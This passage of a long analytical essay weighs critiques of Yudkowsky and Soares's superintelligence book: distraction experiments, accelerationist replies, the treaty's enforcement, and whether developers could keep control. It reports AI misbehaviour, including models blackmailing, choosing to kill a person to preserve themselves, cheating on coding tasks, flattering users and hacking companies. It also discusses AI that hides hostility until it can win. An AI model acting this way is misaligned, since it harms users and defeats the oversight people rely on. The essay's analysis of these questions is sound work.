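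The proposed ban matters for this claim as well as for the one about intentions, because the book's effect on the industry depends on how much of it people believe. Someone who accepts all of it will want the companies' main project outlawed, while someone who accepts only that AI will be incredibly powerful may invest in those companies. Many of the reviewers who found the danger credible also thought that a ban would never happen. A reader who agreed with them would conclude that superintelligence is coming and that nobody will stop it, and Becker and Johnson both worry about this sense of inevitability.

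Believing only half of the book's argument is most dangerous in governments. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that the doomsday narrative feeds a race between nations to develop AI. Yudkowsky and Soares tell governments that superintelligence would defeat any human opponent and also kill whoever built it. A minister who remembers only the first claim has a reason to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares can't prevent this by being earnest, but they can reduce the risk by insisting on the second claim, as they do on the cover.

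Becker is probably right that Yudkowsky's warnings helped start companies that he now wants to restrain. There is no good evidence that the 2025 book has helped them further, and if governments adopted its main proposal, the companies would lose a great deal.

### Whether extinction talk displaces present harms

*Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, according to a reply titled *Big bang, low bar*. *Big bang, low bar* also describes how the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street that year. The risks the critics had in mind included biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

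If she is right that talk of extinction diverts people, reading about it should make them worry less about these present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

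Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups at random. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about AI's immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style the same across topics. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

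As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis, however, predicts that ratings of immediate harms will fall.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
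| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing many hypotheses at once, and some will produce low p-values by luck. Only the first change in the table, a rise, meets the usual standard of 0.05.

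The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the one result that fits the distraction hypothesis, and it only just misses the standard. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one. That study's estimate was a rise of 0.11, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as the second study suggested is unlikely.

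People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Their concern about immediate harms was too strong for extinction headlines to displace easily.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and voters' worries are only part of the complaint. Gebru and *Nature* were also concerned about which experts ministers consult and what governments spend money on. Hoes herself says only, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.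 It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding for organisations in the field, grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. These examples show that governments kept dealing with present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The British summit of 2023, which concentrated on existential risk, is a better example for the critics, though Swoboda and colleagues think that focus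 was natural for an international meeting.

They concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer can spend its effort on removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Conversely, MIRI's treaty would leave existing chatbots in use and do nothing about unfair hiring software, so a legislature that passed only the treaty would leave most of Bender and Hanna's complaints unaddressed. The economist Maximilian Kasy, whose argument yomoyomo recounts, fears that talk of a contest between humanity and AI hides the more serious conflict between the people who control AI and the people subject to it.

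Campaigners for AI regulation have a practical reason to take this criticism seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty imagining exponential growth. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction affects the public too little to crowd out many other concerns, but it is also a poor way to build the movement that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

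### What the charge would do to the premises

Even if Becker were entirely right and every warning, sincere or not, made AI companies richer, that would not change any of the book's five premises, because they are about machines and not about who profits.

If true, the charge matters to readers who rely on testimony. Many of the reviewers took the danger seriously partly because well-known people had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If a chief executive would sign it whether or not he believed it, because it makes his company look important, his signature is no evidence of the risk. Readers who accept the charge should therefore give little weight to Altman's warnings. They have no such reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could criticise AI freely, or the many academic signatories who had no AI company to promote.

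If publishing the book mainly attracted money to the industry, Yudkowsky and Soares should have spent their time on private meetings with officials, or written about the treaty and said less about how powerful superintelligence would be. That would be a criticism of their campaign. Becker's other objections could do more harm to their thesis, especially the one about why a machine would want everything, and those objections don't depend on whether the book helped the industry.

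## The case against the book from those who want faster AI development

Unlike Becker, who fears that warnings of extinction help AI companies, accelerationists fear that the warnings will slow the companies down. They want faster AI development because they expect it to bring better medicine and much more wealth, and they think attempts to hold it back do more harm than good. Their best-known text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He also listed existential risk among ideas that he accused of demoralising society.

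The manifesto attacks a movement and came out two years before the book. Few accelerationists have answered the book in detail since. The main exception is Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, whose founders, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, published a reply in November 2025. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they begin by admitting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. But they chose the book because it comes closer than anything else to a standard case for doom, and they address its arguments. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, which accompanies a video about the book, includes three critiques of it, of which only Mechanize's is by people who want to speed up AI.

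### What a year of delay would cost

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares set out, on their opponents' behalf, the popular argument that people will die if superintelligence is delayed. Enough scientific progress could cure cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing, the argument goes, and a superintelligence could get there far sooner than people can, so every year without one means deaths it would have prevented. Mechanize's essay doesn't make this argument.

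Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply that a superintelligence would also kill the people it was meant to save. They add that researchers can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines with the help of narrow AI, and that dying people can sign up for brain preservation in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Both still want superintelligence eventually, but they want people to take the time to build it properly rather than rush.

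Brain preservation is the weakest part of this reply, because nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. Narrow AI is more promising, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much medical research it could do. If that research comes to depend on better general models, a ban on those models might slow it more than they suggest. They also complain that nobody has asked the sick whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure, but nobody has asked the sick whether they would accept a ban either.

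Yudkowsky and Soares call it madness to accept that a rogue superintelligence would probably kill us and gamble anyway. They allow that someone who simply doesn't believe this is in a different position. So the size of the risk matters, and an illustration with invented figures shows how much.

Suppose a superintelligence that turned out well would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths in the world, and that extinction would kill eight billion people. A ten-year delay would then lead to 300 million more deaths. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by 300 million ÷ 8 billion, or 3.75 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for a longer delay and a smaller medical benefit.

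| Deaths prevented each year | Length of delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 10 years | 3.75 points |
| 30 million | 50 years | 18.75 points |
| 3 million | 10 years | 0.375 points |
| 3 million | 50 years | 1.875 points |

With the larger benefit and a 2 percent risk, the bottom of Scott Aaronson's range, a ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the danger completely, because it would save only 160 million lives. At the 10 percent risk that Scher and colleagues assume, removing the danger would save 800 million lives, which would justify a delay of about 27 years but not a halt of several decades. At Soares's 95 percent, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to about 91 percent.

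Two assumptions could each change these results tenfold. The first is that the cures would reach most of the people who need them, as they must to prevent 30 million deaths a year. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, doubts that they would, since many of the worst diseases already have cures and people who can't pay still die of them. The second is that only people alive now count. Adding 72 billion people who might live later makes extinction ten times worse, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a ten-year delay then falls below 0.4 percentage points. Including economic growth, which the example leaves out, would raise that threshold because poverty also shortens lives.

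The calculation depends mainly on whether a delay lowers the risk. If a superintelligence would be just as dangerous after a ten-year halt, the halt would postpone the risk of extinction without reducing it. Ten more years for everyone is worth a great deal if that risk is 95 percent, as Soares estimates, but much less if it is 2 percent, when the medical benefits of faster development could easily outweigh it. Accelerationists therefore have a much better case if people make AI safe mainly by building it, as Mechanize's founders think.

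### Learning by building

Mechanize's founders point out that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing one version after another and fixing what went wrong. They say OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way, without anyone discovering a "solution to AI alignment". If safety improves this way, a halt would stop much of the work that makes later systems safe.

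The founders are attacking premise 5, that there is no second attempt. They reject the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between an AI too weak to resist its makers and one that could kill everyone. Microsoft, they write, is somewhere in between, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where people can watch them fail and correct them. Similarly, they argue that many generations of genetic engineering might produce people who could defeat everyone else, but that there would be plenty of chances to notice trouble along the way.

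In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow AI progress would not remove the danger, just as enslaved dragons would roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grew. The founders reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer. Their objection is fair, because the analogy assumes that the dragons stay hostile whatever their owners do, which is the point in dispute.

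The book's case for premise 5 contains a better answer. Slow progress gives engineers more time to test their ideas, but they still have to do so on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Repeated fixing works well for faults that engineers can see, but an AI that would turn on people only when it expected to win would have no reason to reveal that fault earlier.

Still, not every dangerous AI would judge its own strength correctly, and one that acted too soon would give people a warning. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 partly support Mechanize on this point, since people discovered the attack and could shut the agents down. But they also count against the claim of steady improvement, because they came after GPT-5 and their behaviour was worse than most of what OpenAI had been patching before.

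### Evolution and upbringing

Mechanize's founders aim most of their criticism at premise 3, that an AI's goals will not be the ones its developers intended. The book relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection to support this premise, and the founders think the comparison is wrong. Selection works only on genes. The genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and nothing of what an animal learns during its life, so selection can shape motives only roughly. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts each weight directly, based on how a small change to it would affect the result.

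The founders think training an AI is more like the way a brain learns than like evolution. If so, what an AI is trained on is a good guide to how it will behave. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably think so too.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a part of the book's supplement that they finished in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that gradient descent differs from natural selection. They put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. They wrote that gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection can encode in genes over a thousand generations.

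But Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that our ancestors did better if they seemed like good friends, and because genes couldn't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, the simplest solution was to produce people who really were friendly. Gradient descent can give an AI an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce the appearance of friendliness without the real thing. They add that an AI can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

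This is a serious answer, but it changes the argument. If people became honest because of features of evolution that training lacks, then evolution is a poor model of training, as Mechanize claims, and the sucralose example is weaker evidence. The remaining claim is that training can fix how an AI behaves without fixing why it behaves that way. Mechanize's example of the child doesn't refute this, because children are born with brains that evolved to absorb other people's values.

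Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that an AI could behave well across a huge range of situations and still have almost any motive. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a reason to doubt it. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives it human-like concepts. The model has to understand "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early, so later training might strengthen a concept of honesty that is already there. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, as Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, but a developer whose model already has the concept has an easier job than natural selection had.

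### Blackmail as a human failing

Mechanize's founders also object that the book's chapter on misalignment contains almost no research. They counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about a fictional AI called Mink. The closest thing to evidence they found was a list in the supplement.

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce that list, under *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, with a sensible test. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so researchers should look at unusual cases. They give six:

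- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Mechanize's founders answer that bad behaviour by AIs is not alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare. They think Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making humans more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

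The founders are right about the word "alien". A system that learned from human writing could have picked up most of these habits there. But it could also have learned from the worst of that writing, and a superintelligent blackmailer would be dangerous whether its motives were human or not. The comparison with enhanced humans works only if the AI resembles a decent person all the way through. Under *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that acting nicely 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent nice. They suggest that a superintelligence with nearly every human value might still create a bad future if it lacked, say, any liking for novelty. That example doesn't support their prediction of extinction, because a machine that shared nearly all our values would presumably object to killing us, even if it made the future dull.

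Mechanize also disputes the evidence from jailbreaks, which are odd prompts that get models to break their rules. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the resulting behaviour as a guide to how a smarter AI would act in a new environment. Mechanize's founders see no reason to expect a superintelligence to live in a world where an opponent chooses what it sees. But humans invented sucralose without anyone tricking them into wanting it, and a more capable AI might likewise create options that it never met in training. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, where they imagine Claude inventing something that is to harmlessness what birth control is to passing on genes.

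### Whether anything could refute the theory

The word "unfalsifiable" in the title of Mechanize's essay refers to a more basic complaint. The founders want predictions about weaker systems that could turn out to be false. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. In their view, the theory would most naturally predict that AI models plot to kill everyone when used in situations that never came up in training. Millions of people use models in such situations every day, and they rarely if ever catch one doing this.

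Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives. The founders think this reasoning could make anyone look sinister. They argue that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should seriously suspect poison without specific evidence of a plot.

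The cookie analogy is less damaging to the book than it looks. We trust a colleague's cookies because we know a great deal about people, and hardly any of them poison an office. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Current models also couldn't kill everyone even if they wanted to, so the lack of attempts is unsurprising on either view. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask instead what mechanisms produce the models' good behaviour, and what those mechanisms would lead a superintelligence to pursue.

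Evidence helps to choose between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. If both give a polite conversation a 99 percent chance, even a million polite conversations won't help. Unusual cases can help, but if blackmail by a model supports the theory, then repeated refusals to blackmail anyone should weaken it. When some Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that many brittle imitations of harmlessness would resist too. That is a reasonable reply to one result, but if they explain away every good result this way, Mechanize's charge is correct.

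The founders add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. This excuses them for not giving a date, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the friendliness of language models, because what training does to an AI's behaviour is close to the centre of their theory.

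The book's thesis would be disproved if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and everyone survived, but no government could use that test to decide whether to allow the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their theory easier to check by predicting, for example, that more capable models will break rules more often when nothing indicates that they are being watched. If several generations of models did so less often, that would count against the theory.

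Mechanize's founders also call the book's method closer to theology than to science. They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about an ultrapowerful being that doesn't exist, explain it through allegory, and offer a choice between alignment and total extinction. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because although wrong, it at least starts from observation. The description fits the parables quite well, but it is harder to reconcile with the founders' own reply. They argue that the six cases point to human drives and so to the opposite conclusion, which implies that the theory can be tested against evidence.

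### Prediction, steering and complex systems

The founders say little about premise 2, that training produces systems that pursue goals, or premise 4, that a superintelligence would win. The reviewer for Reason, an American libertarian magazine, attacks both. The reviewer is milder than Andreessen and wants governments to deal with cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption, but regards the ban as an attempt to outlaw a technology that already improves health and productivity.

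Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer thinks this definition assumes their conclusion, because it implies that anything intelligent tries to change the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. According to the reviewer, language models only predict, and when companies turn them into agents, programmers write the parts that set goals and make plans.

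The complaint about the definition is fair, but premise 2 doesn't need the definition, because it is a claim about which systems training favours. The account of agents is also out of date. Since o1, developers have used reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to carry out long tasks, so programmers no longer write all the planning by hand.

The reviewer's argument about complex systems is better. Nobody designed the market economy or fully understands it, yet it predicts and steers in the book's sense, and it has made people richer. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does. Some of these systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut to finding out what they will do, so more intelligence would not bring complete control.

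That is a good reason to doubt any takeover as smooth as Sable's. It doesn't show that humans would win, because a superintelligence would only have to predict events better than its opponents. Stockfish, for example, beats people at chess without calculating the game to the end. Markets serve people largely because people have money to spend and work to sell, so they might serve machines instead if machines did most of the work and owned most of the property.

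The reviewer also worries that if Yudkowsky's rhetoric convinces people that AI means certain death, they might hand control of it to governments and established firms, and some might turn to terrorism. Yudkowsky and Soares caution against terrorism in a two-sentence footnote. Like much of Andreessen's manifesto, this complaint is about what a movement might lead people to do, and it would be just as serious if all five premises were true.

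## Objections to the ban and its enforcement

A reader can believe that superintelligence would be deadly and still oppose the ban. Supporting it also requires believing that it would work, that nothing milder would, and that it would do less harm than it prevents. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier says she seriously worries about superintelligent AI, yet she calls the book's proposals for monitoring chips "draconian". Conversely, Scher and colleagues point out that someone with no fear of rogue machines might back a halt to prevent mass unemployment or the misuse of AI.

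### Whether governments would agree

Steven Levy of Wired thought the book's remedies even less likely than the catastrophe it predicts. MIRI largely agrees about the present. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the same agreement, answers that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't". A near miss or a surge of public support might change governments' minds.

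That shows only that a reversal is possible, so MIRI also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Next they would open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. They would then negotiate binding limits while testing verification methods together, and other countries would join later.

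In a note, the book's own treaty proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against small first steps of this kind on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Governments are less likely to accept a complete treaty at once than a gradual series of steps, but the gradual route lets companies keep training better models in the meantime.

Yudkowsky doubts that modest requests would win more support. According to The Argument, he finds it insane to warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies for voluntary audits. The same review cites a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 percent were more excited. Those figures suggest that many Americans would be open to regulation, but not that they would support bombing data centres. A treaty would also need the Chinese government's agreement.

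In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly answer that no government that understood the danger would want to race. They admit that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. This is a problem for Scher and colleagues, who assume a 10 percent risk in arguing for a halt. A risk of that size could justify a halt without making every government want one, so the treaty would depend heavily on enforcement.

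### The steps of enforcement

The draft treaty in the book's supplement leads from a list of chips to the use of force.

| Step | What the draft provides | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | States list all clusters above 16 H100s within 120 days and update the list every 90 days | Lost research, economic damage |
| Inspection | Inspectors, cameras and power measurements show continuously what the chips are doing | Surveillance, concentrated power |
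| Detection | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers report hidden projects; inspectors can demand access to a site within 24 hours | Cheating by a rival |
| Warning | The accused state acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days | Delay while a secret project continues |
| Force | States may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, normally after sanctions | Nuclear war |

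### Research and the economy

States would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction. Governments wouldn't have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but people with smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

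Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies can't be implemented "and would tank the global economy if they were". Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets but, like Collier, they give no estimate. Investors who were counting on better models would presumably lose a lot of money, while businesses could keep using the models they have. It is unclear how far the losses would spread, and a government would want to know that before signing.

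The loss to research is clearer. MIRI notes that 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with that many chips would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, that would count as approval, but it could extend the review as often as it liked, subject to appeal. The draft also restricts new training methods that make AI more efficient to use, which might prevent researchers from making a medical model cheaper for hospitals to run.

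Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a limit set too low hampers a few people, while one set too high kills everyone. Collier replies, in effect, that this depends on how the danger arises. She thinks their limit follows from the belief that a single superintelligence will emerge, that other systems won't be able to monitor or counter it, and that it will be able to improve its own code until the amount of hardware hardly matters. Many other researchers expect several AI systems to become more capable over years, giving people chances to catch them misbehaving. Someone who agrees with those researchers could fear an AI takeover and still set the limit far higher.

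### A limit that weakens with time

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same protection. The limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fourth year the limit would cover some home computers.

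Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of average progress, and governments might get little warning of the next such invention.

The draft treaty would let the agency's director lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the executive council would have to approve the change. But each reduction would bring more people's machines under inspection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think trying to would be morally undesirable.

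Much therefore depends on how well the research ban works. If it slowed progress so that a threefold gain took ten years instead of one, the limit would take 40 years to fall to 0.2 H100s. Nobody knows whether a ban could achieve that. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall by two-thirds every year.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

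In *AI doomers will doom us*, a blog post about the wider movement, Haldar argues that looking into every data centre in the world would require "an all-seeing police state". The blogger Scott Alexander takes the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He points out that governments already regulate the factories that make the sedative Xanax, and most people never notice. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies, so he expects regulating them to be a nuisance for the industry but have little effect on anyone else's freedom.

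Alexander has the better case on chip regulation, the part of the treaty he is defending, and the comparison with nuclear arms control is also strongest there. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A large data centre is similarly hard to hide, and its chips come from very few suppliers. Inspectors could also limit what the chips do by allowing only slow cables between them, because with the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one.

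It is harder to tell what a finished model is being used for. A laboratory could ask an existing model to do forbidden AI research, and from outside this might resemble ordinary use. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, thought in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment looks weaker now, because METR concluded in 2026 that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The drafters had warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would need more invasive measures to control their use as well as their training. A treaty signed now would therefore need more surveillance than the one they drafted.

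The research ban is intrusive. The drafters count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and some 70,000 people who attend the top conferences. The agency could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. The drafters cite a possible template for severe penalties, the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for disclosing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. This is far short of the surveillance of every citizen that Haldar fears, but governments would be watching people because of what they know, even if they had done nothing wrong.

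Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. That is a good argument for readers who think developers could control such a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could, in which case those few people would gain no power and die with everyone else. The reply also depends on superintelligence being fairly near. If it is 40 years away, people would live under the treaty's powers for decades before the alternative became a threat.

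### Whether a rival could cheat

Ball, in The Spectator Australia, mocks the idea that the superpowers would trust one another to keep their commitments. But MIRI's drafters, Scher and colleagues, assume that the United States and China will suspect each other of hiding chips, so they want inspectors to locate existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations.

Finding all the data centres would be difficult. The ban's drafters think that those with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Smuggling adds to the problem, and the reviewer for The Argument notes that the United States can't even stop its own advanced chips from being sold to China.

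The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24 operations. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days, and could reach 10^25 in four months. GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model above 10^25. Such a cluster could therefore repeat what companies did years ago, which would pose little immediate danger with present algorithms but could be a serious threat with much better ones.

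The procedure for inspecting suspected sites also has weaknesses. In the supplement's treaty, a majority of a 15-member council can order an inspection, so neither superpower could block one alone. But a state would face at most 20 inspections a year, and the inspectors would need its approval. In the version for the United States and China, the two initially make up the whole council and decide unanimously, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies. The drafters also want governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers, a protection missing from the nuclear treaties.

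An essay in the magazine Persuasion calls a ban on superintelligence "a tall order" but achievable with existing statecraft. It says people had similar doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has since detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that North Korea built nuclear weapons but hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die.

Both examples concern using a weapon after someone has built it. A government can keep a bomb in storage for decades, but if the book is right, a superintelligence would act without waiting for its owner's decision. The ban therefore has to prevent anyone from building one, and on that measure the nuclear record is worse. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. The drafters acknowledge these failures and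 ask for a stronger commitment, but nobody has shown that governments can enforce one without a single exception. Even a false suspicion could be dangerous, because leaders who feared a rival's secret project might, as Scher and colleagues admit, consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Warning, force and the risk of war

The draft treaty's deadlines are short because AI projects move quickly. An accused state has five days to explain itself, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even so, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, before the state had to acknowledge the complaint. A run a hundred times larger would take almost four months, leaving time for an inspection and sanctions.

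According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement by Scher and colleagues authorises targeted military action. If other measures fail, a state can attack on its own judgment that the evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

Ball thinks this plan would have "a huge chance" of starting a global nuclear war that would itself exterminate humanity. He doubts, for example, that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition should announce clearly what it would do, so that nobody miscalculates. They add that even a leader who didn't believe in the danger would probably not want to defy a coalition that did. If war came anyway, they think saving the human race would justify it.

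They point to the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, and the draft treaty also cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. After North Korea tested one in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which didn't stop the programme. The United States and China, the countries best placed to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons. The precedents therefore mainly support using force against countries without them, where Ball's objection is weakest.

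The Iranian case may also discourage states from registering their chips, because a government that feared its rivals could reasonably see the register as a list of targets. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and in 2025 Israel and the United States struck both. The drafters cite this to show that gathering equipment in a few places makes it easier to destroy in a crisis.

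Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on what it would prevent. Suppose bombing a data centre had a 10 percent chance of starting a war that killed two billion people. The expected death toll would be 200 million, or 2.5 percent of the world's population. Counting only these deaths, the strike would make sense if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points.

If the book is right, a project on the verge of superintelligence could easily meet that test. But companies had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, so a run just above the treaty's limit of 10^24 that used the algorithms of 2025 could not meet it. Yet the draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. It requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate, but each government would judge that for itself before attacking.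 The drafters could answer part of Ball's objection by setting a much higher threshold for military action than for inspection.

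## Whether developers could keep control of a superintelligence

Some critics expect AI to improve quickly but still reject the book's conclusion. The reviewer for Understanding AI thinks it is complacent to dismiss superintelligence as too far away to worry about, but finds the case for doom unconvincing. Even if everyone agreed on when superintelligence would arrive, they would still disagree about whether developers could control it.

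Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book for the legal publication Lawfare in December 2025, divides this disagreement into three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares settle none of them, so Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5 percent is premature. He also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to claim they have won the argument, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

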